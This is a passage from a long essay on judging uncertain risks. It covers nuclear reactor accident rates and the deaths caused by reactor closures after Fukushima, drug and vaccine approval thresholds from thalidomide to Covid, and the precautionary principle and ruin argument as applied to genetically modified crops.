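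The accident revived interest in the method. Engineers began to look systematically for precursors, events in which some barriers to a meltdown fail and the others hold. If an accident requires three independent failures, each with a one-in-100 chance, the first two will occur together about 100 times for every complete accident, which gives people many chances to notice the problem. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that has long criticised the NRC, reports 52 significant precursors between 1969 and 1979, with Three Mile Island the most serious and Browns Ferry next. But a single cause can disable all the barriers at once, without such warning.

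### The record since 1979

In 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, during a badly run test. In March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. A tsunami then flooded its backup generators and electrical equipment, and three reactor cores melted. Lewis and colleagues had listed tsunamis in 1978 among the events that could disable several safety systems at once. In 2008 the plant's owner, Tepco, calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, far above the height the plant was designed for, but it asked for further study instead of building defences. The plant kept running without protection against such a wave while Tepco waited for a better calculation.

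The world's power reactors have now accumulated a little over 20,000 reactor-years. The rate of core melts depends on what one counts:

| What is counted | Number | Approximate reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents worldwide | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Melted cores worldwide | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Accidents without Chernobyl | 2 | 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Melted cores without Chernobyl | 4 | 20,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
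| United States only | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |

The observed rate is two to five times the study's estimate of one accident in 20,000 reactor-years. Chance could explain much of the difference. If the estimate were exactly right, there would be about an 8% chance of three or more accidents in 20,000 reactor-years. With only three accidents, the true worldwide rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 2,000 to one in 30,000.

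Some of the study's defenders made less accurate estimates than the study itself. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*, an industry-sponsored reply to Lewis, concluded that the study's melt rate was most likely 12 times too high. If the worldwide rate had been that low, the expected number of accidents by now would be only about 0.1.

Specialists disagree about whether these accidents belong in one total. The Chernobyl reactor used graphite, could surge in power when its cooling water boiled, and had no Western-style containment building. Rasmussen's team had considered only American water-cooled reactors, so Chernobyl is weak evidence about the accuracy of the team's estimates. One tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, and counting them separately treats them as independent. But excluding every accident with unusual causes would make any technology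 look safe, since operators usually fix the causes of the last accident.

Safety may also have improved. Rasmussen's team warned against multiplying their rate by the number of reactors expected in 2000, because later plants should be safer. No power reactor has melted down since 2011, over more than 6,000 reactor-years. But at a rate of one accident in 6,700 reactor-years, there would be about a 40% chance of no accidents over that period, so the record is weak evidence of improvement.

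The study's estimates of the consequences seem to have been further off. It estimated that about 80% of meltdowns would force people out of less than 20 square miles, and that the largest possible accident would force them out of 290. Japan's evacuation zones around Fukushima covered roughly 440 square miles. The study modeled evacuation as a way to save lives, but at Fukushima the evacuation killed far more people than radiation is expected to.

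### Deaths from closing reactors

After Fukushima, Japan gradually shut down all its reactors, and Germany closed eight of its 17 at once. Economists have since estimated how many deaths these closures caused.

In Japan, imported fossil fuels replaced nuclear power and electricity prices rose, by as much as 38% in some regions. Prices rose most where utilities had relied most on nuclear power. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi used this variation in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* to estimate how much less electricity people in 21 large cities used as prices rose, and how many more died in very cold weather as a result. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014. Those cities held 28% of the population, so the same effect across the country would mean about 4,600 deaths. They compared this with an estimated 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from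 radiation.

The main objection is that the government was also urging people to save electricity. If people responded more strongly in the regions where prices rose most, the method would overstate the deaths caused by higher prices. Many Japanese homes also use kerosene heaters, which makes the link between electricity prices and cold rooms less direct. However, the estimate leaves out deaths from the pollution that the extra fossil fuels caused, which would raise the total.

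The closures after the Fukushima accident could only prevent future accidents, so the deaths they caused need to be weighed against the deaths expected from those accidents, not against Fukushima's toll. Japan had about 50 usable reactors left, which would have run for at most 200 reactor-years in those four years. At the worldwide rate of one melted core in 4,000 reactor-years, the closures would be expected to prevent about 0.05 core melts. To balance the 4,600 deaths from the closures, each melt would have had to kill about 92,000 people. If Japan's earthquakes and tsunamis made melts ten times as likely there, the figure would still be about 9,200, several times the toll at Fukushima.

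That is a strong argument against shutting down every reactor for a long time, but a weaker one against pausing them for a few months for inspection. The tsunami had just revealed a specific flaw that inspectors could look for at other plants, and a short pause would have caused fewer deaths from high prices. It would also have made sense to restart each reactor as it passed, beginning with those least exposed to tsunamis.

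In Germany the harm came mainly from air pollution. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) trained a computer model on hourly data about electricity demand, weather, prices and power plants to predict how much each plant would have produced between 2011 and 2017 with and without the closures, which by then covered ten reactors. They found that coal plants and imports had mostly replaced the lost nuclear power. They estimated that the extra pollution caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year, as World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out* reports.

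Jarvis and colleagues first estimated the total cost at $12 billion a year, with these deaths making up more than 70% of it. The version they published two years later (Jarvis et al., 2022) put it at €3 billion to €8 billion. Even the lower figure is hard to justify by the accidents avoided. At the worldwide rate, ten reactors would have about 0.0025 meltdowns a year, so each meltdown would have to cost €1.2 trillion, more than six times Japan's official 2016 estimate for Fukushima. For the number of deaths to be equal, each meltdown would have to kill 440,000 people. Most predictions of the eventual deaths from Chernobyl range from about 4,000 among the people most exposed to tens of thousands across Europe.

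Critics of the German estimate question its assumption about what would have happened without the closures. German coal plants produced about as much electricity in 2017 as in 2010, while the capacity of wind, solar and other renewables more than doubled. Jarvis and colleagues assume that Germany would have built the same renewable plants and also kept its reactors, so coal use would have fallen. But if ending nuclear power helped win support for renewables, some of those plants might not have been built otherwise, and the closures caused fewer deaths than the model implies. Hourly data from power plants cannot settle this. However, the German government adopted ambitious targets for renewables in 2010, while it was still planning to keep the reactors open longer, so most of the growth would probably have happened anyway.

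Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023. In a 2015 survey, 81% of residents supported the closures. People may reasonably have cared about nuclear waste or distrusted the companies that ran the plants, but deaths from air pollution are also easy to overlook because nobody can identify which deaths it caused.

Lewis was right about the uncertainty, but this decision did not require a precise accident rate. The conclusion would hold in both countries even if the true rate were five times the observed one.

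### Faster licensing in 2025 and 2026

American regulators have used calculated risk to relax rules as well as to tighten them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes its approach as "risk-informed", meaning it combines probabilities with engineering judgment. In a 2000 report, the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that the agency was cutting safety margins based on incomplete and inaccurate risk assessments, and asked it to stop until the assessments were corrected.

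In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to rewrite its rules by November 2026. In the order, he accused the agency of trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" while ignoring the downsides of that caution. He told the NRC to reconsider the assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation adds to the risk of cancer. Dropping that assumption would lower the calculated deaths from an accident without making any reactor safer. If the assumption is wrong, dropping it would also make the calculation more accurate.

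In 2026 the NRC adopted Part 53, a new licensing rule for advanced reactors that relies more on risk assessment and less on detailed requirements written for water-cooled plants. In March it also authorized the company TerraPower to build a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, after a safety review of about 18 months.

Supporters of these changes say that slow reviews keep coal and gas plants running, and the German deaths lend that argument some support. A deadline also forces the agency to concentrate on the largest dangers, as Lewis and colleagues wanted risk assessment to do. Critics reply that a fixed deadline may pass before anyone has answered an important question. They add that calculated risks are least reliable for new designs, which have little operating experience. The 20,000 reactor-years come overwhelmingly from other kinds of reactor, so they are of little use for checking the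 calculated risk of a sodium-cooled one.

The Wyoming plant will not have a conventional containment building, and TerraPower will rely on several smaller barriers instead. Defenders of the design point out that liquid sodium works at low pressure, so there is no high-pressure steam to burst out, and that air can cool the reactor if the electricity fails. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, objects that sodium can burn and that the reactor's power could surge. A containment building would also offer some protection if the safety argument is wrong, since it can hold in radioactive material from accidents that nobody predicted. At Three Mile Island, the operators misunderstood what was happening for hours while the core melted, and the building still protected the people outside.

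## Medicines and vaccines: the harm of approving too early and too late

Drug laws put into practice the view that a technology should wait until its risks can be calculated with confidence. In most countries, a company may not sell a new medicine until it has tested the medicine on people and a government agency has accepted the results. Agencies have made this decision thousands of times, so researchers can estimate the harm of both waiting and going ahead.

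### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

Many doctors outside the United States prescribed the sedative thalidomide in the late 1950s, including to pregnant women with morning sickness. It caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. In September 1960, an American company applied to sell it. Under the law at the time, the application would take effect unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected within a set period. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer who reviewed the application, kept objecting that the company had not tested the drug adequately. She had still not approved it in late 1961, when a German doctor linked the drug to birth defects.

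Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market, but patients still received it because companies could hand out experimental drugs with almost no supervision. Seidman (1977), in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, reports that 1,200 American doctors received more than 2.5 million tablets. About 20,000 patients took the drug, and ten deformed babies were born to women who got it this way. The doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that it was experimental.

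Congress responded in October 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris amendments. Companies now had to submit their testing plans before giving a drug to people, and the FDA no longer had to decide by a deadline. Companies also had to prove with well-controlled studies that a drug worked, whereas the old law had required only evidence of safety. The requirement to prove effectiveness came from earlier Senate hearings about expensive drugs of doubtful value and had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative.

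The new law might not have stopped thalidomide either. Two drug researchers cited in the magazine Regulation (2024) concluded that it would not have, because animal tests could have missed the danger unless they used the right strain of rodent. Kelsey's delay protected Americans mainly because it allowed time for evidence to arrive from countries that had not waited. If every country had waited, nobody would have had that evidence.

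### What a trial measures, and who gets the blame

In a typical trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the new drug or to a placebo (or an existing treatment). Random assignment makes the groups similar, so any difference in their health comes from the drug or from chance. By convention, the drug passes if a useless drug would do at least as well by chance no more than 2.5% of the time.

A regulator can err by approving a harmful or useless drug or by withholding a good one. A stricter approval threshold makes the first error rarer but the second more common. A larger trial can reduce both, but it takes longer, and patients go without the drug in the meantime.

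Like the polyoma study in mice, a drug trial cannot rule out rare harms. A drug that injures none of 3,000 participants could still injure about 1,000 in a million users.

Regulators have good reason to fear wrongful approvals more than wrongful delays. Anyone can see a child injured by thalidomide and trace the injury to the drug, but a patient who dies while a good drug is under review seems to have died of the disease. Seidman quotes Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, as saying that the agency could not find one congressional hearing into a failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals had been too frequent to count. The FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, and several of its staff attributed this to one official who distrusted the companies and thought the market already had enough drugs.

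Some of this caution is defensible. A sedative's benefits are too small to justify severe harm, and the people thalidomide harmed most had not chosen to take it. But the same caution makes much less sense for a drug that might treat a fatal disease.

### Peltzman's estimate

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1973) tried to estimate the losses caused by the 1962 amendments. Companies in the United States introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient that nobody had sold before) a year between 1951 and 1962, but only 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman fitted a model to the years before the law, relating the number of new drugs to the size of the drug market and spending on doctors. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, and he attributed the entire shortfall to the amendments.

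Peltzman found little sign that the missing drugs would have been useless. He reasoned that doctors gradually stop prescribing a drug that doesn't work. If companies had been selling many useless drugs before 1962, sales of new drugs should have dropped as doctors gained experience with them, but they hardly did. He estimated that consumers were losing $300 million to $400 million a year in benefits from the missing drugs, and another $50 million because of weaker price competition. They saved at most $100 million to $150 million by avoiding useless drugs, and probably less than half of that. The net loss was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on Americans' spending on medicines.

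Senator Gaylord Nelson, who questioned Peltzman at a hearing in 1973, objected that sales are a poor guide to a drug's medical value. This is a serious weakness, because doctors can misjudge a drug for years, and they got much of their information from the drug companies. Peltzman also checked his conclusion against the American Medical Association's evaluations. By his count, the association seriously doubted the effectiveness of 8 of 80 drugs from 1960 to 1962, but only 2 of 94 from 1964 to 1970. So the law may have improved the average new drug, though Peltzman calculated that bad ones wasted little money in either period.

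Nelson also demanded that Peltzman name one important drug that British patients could get and Americans could not. Peltzman, who was not a pharmacologist, mentioned practolol, a heart drug. Britain withdrew it from general use a few years later because it had damaged some patients' eyes.

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, criticised Peltzman for blaming the law for every missing drug that his model could not explain. Companies might have been running out of easy discoveries, and thalidomide had made doctors and manufacturers more cautious whatever the law required. They compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules in the 1960s. New drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States over the decade and about threefold in Britain. They concluded that regulation had multiplied the cost of each new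 American drug by 1.8 to 2.3, which was more than a third of the total increase. Peltzman therefore probably overstated the law's effect, but it was still large.

The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the drugs and judged that Britain gained more from getting them early than it lost to side effects. His university's research team reported in Regulation's *Rx* (1979) that, in the nine areas of medicine it studied, three to four times as many new drugs had become available only in Britain as only in the United States. But Wardell had told senators in 1974 that the FDA had improved markedly.

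In a 1985 article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Dale Gieringer estimated that FDA delays caused between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths a decade, while being stricter than other countries prevented at most about 10,000 casualties. The estimate of deaths is very uncertain because it depends on how many people each delayed drug would have saved. But if the true figure is anywhere in that range, the delays did more harm than good.

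### Matching the threshold to the disease

Instead of asking whether the FDA was too strict overall, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated how strict it should be for each disease. They measured the cost of each error as lost health, on a scale from 0 (no loss) to 1 (death). Approving a useless drug exposes patients to its side effects, which they set at 0.07 per patient for every drug. Rejecting a good drug leaves patients with the disease, so its cost depends on how severe the disease is under existing treatment:

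severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) ÷ (deaths + people living with the disease)

Here each year lived with disability counts only in proportion to how disabling it is. An earlier version of the paper, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), gives a severity of 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. If a drug is equally likely to work or not, the expected cost of a trial and the decision that follows is:

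½ × [(N × 0.07 × α) + (N × severity × β) + cost of the trial]

N is the number of patients with the disease, α is the chance that a useless drug passes, and β is the chance that a good drug fails. The harm from the trial includes side effects among participants if the drug is useless, and the delay for everyone with the disease if it works. The best trial has the size and threshold that minimize this total. The table gives some results from the 2015 version.

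| Disease | Severity | Chance a useless drug passes | Chance a good drug fails | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1.2% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1.3% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1.5% | 1,633 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 1.7% | 2,087 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 1.8% | 2,414 |

The 2019 paper gives 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The conventional 2.5% threshold is therefore about ten times too strict for the deadlier disease and somewhat too lax for the milder one. For a patient with pancreatic cancer, missing a good drug does about ten times as much harm as taking a useless one.

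These percentages depend heavily on a guess that a new drug has a 50% chance of working. Montazerhodjat and Lo calculate that if the chance were 60%, the best threshold for pancreatic cancer would nearly double to 51.2%, so a useless drug would be more likely to pass than fail. Someone who thinks such risks can't be calculated could fairly object to the method on these grounds. But the ranking of the diseases is much more reliable than the exact thresholds, and it is enough to show that no single threshold suits them all.

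Companies would also respond to a looser threshold. *Towards More Flexible False Positive Control in Phase III Randomized Clinical Trials* (2019) warns that the mix of drugs they test might change, and *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) models how approval rules affect companies' incentives and, through them, the quality of approved drugs. If a trial costs $50 million and an approved drug earns $1 billion, testing a drug that the company knows to be useless brings in $25 million on average at the 2.5% threshold, which is less than the trial costs. At 27.9% it brings in $279 million. Companies would then test more useless drugs, and the chance that a tested drug works would fall below 50%.

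### What a longer trial buys

Suppose a drug, if it works, would save 1,000 lives a year for the next ten years, until something better replaces it. A trial enrols 50 patients per group each month, and the regulator decides as soon as enrolment ends. The trial sizes and error rates below come from Montazerhodjat and Lo, who assume a working drug shifts patients' results by one-eighth of the normal spread between patients. The last column gives the expected number of lives lost if the drug works.

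| Patients per group | Length in months | Chance a useless drug passes | Chance a good drug fails | Lost while waiting | Lost to wrongful rejection | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,150 | 23 | 2.5% | 15% | 1,920 | 1,210 | 3,130 |
| 1,345 | 27 | 2.5% | 10% | 2,240 | 780 | 3,020 |
| 1,664 | 33 | 2.5% | 5% | 2,770 | 360 | 3,130 |
| 1,027 | 21 | 27.9% | 1.2% | 1,710 | 100 | 1,810 |

Lengthening the trial from 23 to 27 months saves lives overall, because the regulator becomes less likely to reject a good drug. Lengthening it to 33 months makes the decision more certain, but more patients die during the extra wait than the added certainty saves.

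The last row shows the looser threshold for pancreatic cancer. It results in about 1,200 fewer deaths if the drug works, but makes a useless drug far more likely to reach patients. If the drug has an even chance of working, the looser threshold is better unless a useless drug would kill more than about 570 patients a year. If only one such drug in ten works, that limit falls to about 60.

### Testing the Covid-19 vaccines

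*Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) reports that Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020 and had a batch ready for testing by 7 February. The first volunteer received it on 16 March. That month, experts told Congress to expect a wait of at least a year to 18 months for a vaccine. After small trials to check the dose and common side effects, Moderna and Pfizer each began a trial with tens of thousands of people in late July. The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later.

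Much of the time saved came from overlapping steps that companies usually do one after another. The US government paid for mass production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. This is a good way to shorten a delay, because if the vaccines had failed, the government would have wasted money on the doses but nobody would have been hurt.

Half of the roughly 43,000 people in Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine trial received a placebo. The researchers then waited for participants to catch the virus. Of the first 170 who fell ill, 162 had received the placebo and eight the vaccine, which meant about 95% fewer cases among the vaccinated. The FDA also wanted about two months of safety data after the final dose for at least half the participants.

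More than 50,000 Americans died of Covid in the month between Pfizer's first results and the vaccine's authorisation. Most of them would have died even if the FDA had acted at once, since few doses existed and a vaccine takes weeks to work. Mulligan estimates how many deaths would result from delaying the whole vaccination programme by six months. He assumes 500,000 Covid deaths a year and a vaccine that prevents 90% of them, so the delay would lead to 225,000 deaths, or nearly 9,000 a week. This estimate is probably too high, because many people refuse the vaccine in a real programme.

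Mulligan, who had worked in the Trump White House, also counts the cost of what people did while they had no vaccine, for a total of $0.7 trillion to $2 trillion. That total depends on how much normal life the vaccine would have restored, which he has to assume. He points out that nobody had to prove that closing schools was safe or effective, which is a fair criticism of a rule that demands strict proof only for medicines.

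### Infecting volunteers on purpose

In March 2020 the bioethicist Nir Eyal and the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed a faster way to test vaccines, the human challenge trial. Researchers would give young, healthy volunteers either a vaccine or a placebo and then expose them to the virus. Such a trial would need far fewer people than an ordinary one, and researchers would not have to wait for participants to catch the virus by chance. Tens of thousands of people offered to take part.

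Opponents replied that doctors had no reliable treatment for a volunteer who became seriously ill, and that nobody knew the long-term effects of infection, so volunteers could not properly understand the risk. Results from young volunteers might not apply to the elderly, who needed the vaccine most, and a trial with a few hundred participants could not reveal uncommon side effects.

The danger to volunteers was a weaker objection than it sounds. If the chance of death was one in 10,000, a trial that infected 200 people would cause an average of 0.02 deaths. Living kidney donors accept a risk of about three in 10,000 to help one person. Unlike the emigrants on Clifford's ship, the volunteers would have known of the danger and chosen to accept it. The objections about older people and uncommon side effects were harder to answer, but a challenge trial could still have shown early which vaccines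 were best to test in larger trials.

In practice, trials that deliberately infect volunteers came too late to speed up the first Covid-19 vaccines, because researchers first had to produce a suitable strain of the virus and find a safe dose. The first such study began in Britain in March 2021, after ordinary trials had shown that vaccines worked. It exposed unvaccinated volunteers to the virus to find out how infection develops. Of the 34 people in its main analysis, 18 became infected and none became seriously ill.

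### Deaths averted, and rare blood clots

Researchers at Imperial College London estimated in 2022 that Covid vaccines had prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year, or 19.8 million including deaths missing from official Covid statistics. In 2025, John Ioannidis and colleagues estimated that the vaccines had prevented about 2.5 million deaths through 2024. Their estimate was lower partly because they assumed that infection was less deadly. All these figures depend on models of what would have happened without vaccines, but even the lowest is far larger than the number of deaths from rare side effects.

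In March 2021, more than a dozen European countries suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine after a few recipients developed unusual and sometimes fatal blood clots. By the end of that month, Britain had recorded 79 cases and 19 deaths after about 20 million doses, or roughly four cases per million. About 12,000 people had received the vaccine in the main trials before its approval, far too few to detect such a rare harm.

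The University of Cambridge's Winton Centre, which studies how to communicate risk, compared the vaccine's benefits and harms by age. The table gives its figures per 100,000 people. The benefits are those over 16 weeks at either a low rate of infection or a rate similar to the peak of Britain's winter wave.

| Age | Serious harms from clots | Intensive-care admissions prevented, low infection | Intensive-care admissions prevented, high infection |
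|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 6.9 |
| 30–39 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 24.9 |
| 40–49 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 51.5 |
| 50–59 | 0.4 | 10.5 | 95.6 |
| 60–69 | 0.2 | 14.1 | 127.7 |

When infection rates were low, the risks slightly outweighed the benefits for people in their twenties, but for people in their sixties the benefits were still about 70 times as large as the risks. Britain therefore kept using the vaccine but advised offering a different one to people under 30, and later to people under 40. Denmark, where infection rates were low and other vaccines were available, stopped using it.

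Pausing vaccination for every age group was much harder to justify. If the benefit was spread evenly over the 16 weeks, a one-week delay led to about 0.9 extra intensive-care admissions per 100,000 people in their sixties at the low rate of infection. That is more than four times the harm from clots in that group, and if vaccination later resumed, the delay postponed those clots rather than preventing them.

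The pauses had some value. When the United States suspended Johnson & Johnson's vaccine for ten days in April 2021, officials used the time to look for more cases of a similar clotting problem and to warn doctors that a common treatment for clots could make it worse. Supporters also thought a visible response would protect public trust. But most people polled in France and Germany after the AstraZeneca suspensions considered that vaccine unsafe.

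### American evidence standards in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would require placebo-controlled trials before approving new Covid vaccines for healthy people under 65. For older people and those at higher risk, it would still accept evidence that a vaccine produced antibodies. This follows the logic of Isakov and colleagues, since people with less to gain from a product should want stronger proof that it works. But serious illness is rare among healthy younger adults, so such a trial would have to be very large, and the virus might have changed by the time the trial finished.

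In November 2025 the agency's leaders described a way to approve treatments tailored to a patient's genetic mutation. A conventional trial of such a treatment is often impossible, so the agency would rely on good results in a few patients and a convincing biological explanation.

Draft guidance from January 2026 covered Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with earlier information about the drug and can make trials smaller or shorter. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), companies that want this flexibility must do more work in advance to show how their trial design would perform. This is sensible because a company could otherwise get a weak drug approved by choosing optimistic earlier information.

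In February 2026 the FDA's leaders said the agency would usually require one good trial with supporting evidence, instead of two trials. It had already accepted a single trial for many cancers and rare diseases. If a useless drug has a one in 40 chance of passing each trial, it has a one in 1,600 chance of passing two independent trials. But if a good drug has a 90% chance of passing each trial, requiring two wrongly rejects 19% of good drugs, while requiring one rejects 10%. The change therefore makes more sense for deadly diseases than for mild ones, unless the supporting evidence is strong enough to replace the second trial.

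### When there is no sample to test

Regulators can weigh the two errors this carefully because they can test a medicine on some people and not on others. About 22,000 people received Pfizer's vaccine in its main trial. If it had been dangerous, the placebo group would have helped the researchers recognise the harm, and they could have stopped the trial. A regulator can also withdraw a drug after approval, as many did with thalidomide, though that does not help the people it has already injured.

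Some technologies act on everyone at once, so the first full test may also be the disaster. The physicists at Trinity, for example, could not test whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere by exposing one part of it and keeping another as a control.

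## Genetically modified crops and the precautionary principle

Farmers have grown genetically modified crops on a large scale since 1996. Most of these plants carry a gene from another species that helps them survive a weedkiller or kill insects. Researchers cannot test a crop's effect on a whole ecosystem with the kind of controlled trial used for drugs, and pollen and seed can spread beyond the planted fields. Some governments have therefore judged these crops by the precautionary principle, which allows protective measures before harm is proven.

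### Weak and strong versions

In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed on a weak version of the precautionary principle. They declared that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason for postponing "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". This version requires little else. A government could accept it and still approve every modified crop, because it can weigh gains against losses when deciding which measures are "cost-effective".

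In January 1998 a group of scientists, lawyers and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a stronger version of the precautionary principle. The Wingspread Statement called for precautions against threats to health or the environment "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". It left out Rio's conditions that the damage be serious or irreversible and the measures cost-effective. It also said that the proponent of an activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". If proof means confidence that the risk is acceptable, this would require a technology to wait until its risks can be calculated with confidence.

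European governments wrote the principle into the Maastricht Treaty in 1992 without defining it. The European Union (EU) approved no new modified crop between October 1998 and May 2004, although no law ordered a halt. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling modified food and tracing it from farm to shop. Together they had enough votes to deny any crop the majority it needed.

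In 2000 the European Commission said that officials applying the principle should start from a scientific assessment, compare the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, keep measures proportionate and revise them as evidence arrived. The halt hardly met that standard. Its end depended on new rules rather than on learning whether the crops were dangerous, so it had little option value. The tracing system had some use because it would make a harmful product easier to find and withdraw. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel upheld complaints from the United States, Canada and Argentina that the EU had unduly delayed approvals, but it did not decide whether the crops were safe.

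Europeans gave up little during those years because they had plenty of food. Countries short of food had more to lose. In 2002, after a drought had left Zambia short of food, it refused American maize that might be genetically modified, partly because it feared losing its European export markets.

### Does the principle forbid everything?

Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because every option carries risks. Modified crops might harm people, but banning them might too, by keeping food scarcer or less nutritious. A rule against anything that raises a threat of harm would therefore forbid both approving the crops and banning them. He thought the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. They tend to fear new technology more than familiar problems like malnutrition,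 and to assume that nature is benign.

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner avoids much of this problem by limiting the principle to a few situations. He starts from the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied everywhere, this rule would be far too cautious, since even crossing a road can end in death. Gardiner defends it only when people cannot assign reliable probabilities, some outcomes would be catastrophic, and people care little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees. The feared outcomes must also be realistic.

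Whether these conditions hold depends on who is deciding. A European shopper gives up almost nothing by refusing maize that makes weeding cheaper, so maximin may be reasonable if the catastrophe is realistic and its odds are unknown. But a family whose children may go blind from a poor diet has much to gain from a crop that might prevent the blindness. Gardiner's condition about small gains fails for them, so his principle gives them no reason to refuse the crop.

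The philosopher Daniel Steel answered Sunstein in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014). He argues that any version of the principle must state how serious the harm must be, how good the evidence for it must be, and which precaution follows. People may use a version only if it doesn't also forbid the precaution it recommends. A rule that bans anything with a conceivable path to disaster fails this test, because a ban on modified crops could conceivably lead to disaster through famine. People therefore need a stricter standard of evidence. If they require evidence that the harm already happens on a smaller scale, malnutrition easily qualifies, but ecological collapse from modified crops does not. Steel's reply makes the principle consistent, but people must then compare the evidence for the two dangers, which is much of the work the strong version was supposed to avoid.

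The futurist Max More proposed an opposite rule in 2004, the proactionary principle. He treats the freedom to innovate as valuable in itself and puts the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. Under his rule, they should count the benefits lost to a restriction, rely on science instead of public alarm, and deal with known threats before hypothetical ones. This corrects a bias, also found among drug regulators, toward fearing a harmful approval more than a harmful delay. But More's rule is weakest, and the Wingspread version strongest, when the first proof of danger would be an irreversible disaster, because people who must prove the danger before restricting the technology will be too late.

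### The ruin argument

An argument about irreversible disaster is the basis of the best-known case for banning most modified crops. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, separate ordinary harm from ruin, a loss so complete that no recovery is possible. A gambler who loses some money can play on, but one who loses everything is out of the game. If each gamble carries an independent probability p of ruin, the chance of ruin in n gambles is:

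chance of ruin = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A 0.1% chance looks small, but someone who takes it 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of ruin.

| Risk each time | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Taleb and colleagues conclude that society should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if ruin were inevitable. A person who accepts one gamble because it is small has the same reason to accept the next small one.

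The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the gambles are independent and that the risk stays the same. Suppose instead that inserting genes into crops has a 0.1% chance of being ruinous in itself and is otherwise harmless. Releasing 1,000 crops then carries a total risk of 0.1%, because the crops are either all dangerous or all safe. The total also stays low if people quickly learn to make releases safer. If the first release carries a 0.1% risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total never reaches 0.2%, however many crops follow. The total risk from real crops probably falls somewhere between these cases and the figures in the table.

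Taleb and colleagues have a second argument, which does not depend on repeated exposure to a risk. Because ruin lasts forever, they count its harm as infinite, and any probability above zero multiplied by an infinite harm outweighs every finite benefit. This would explain why one may refuse a technology even if no one can estimate its risk.

Infinite harms can appear on both sides of the decision. The philosopher Henk van den Belt (2003), in *Debating the Precautionary Principle*, compared reasoning from infinite harms to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should worship God because the reward might be infinite. But nobody can completely rule out a jealous Odin who would punish people forever for worshipping God. Similarly, a ban on modified crops might conceivably lead to ruin, for example if a new disease destroyed the main food plants and breeders had given up the quickest way to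 replace them. If both choices carry an infinite expected loss, comparing their expected values can't help anyone choose between them.

Taleb and colleagues partly avoid this problem by treating some risks as practically zero, noting that life has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. But this still requires estimating a probability, and the estimate is shaky because survival is weak evidence of safety here, as it was for colliders.

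### Whether modified crops could cause ruin

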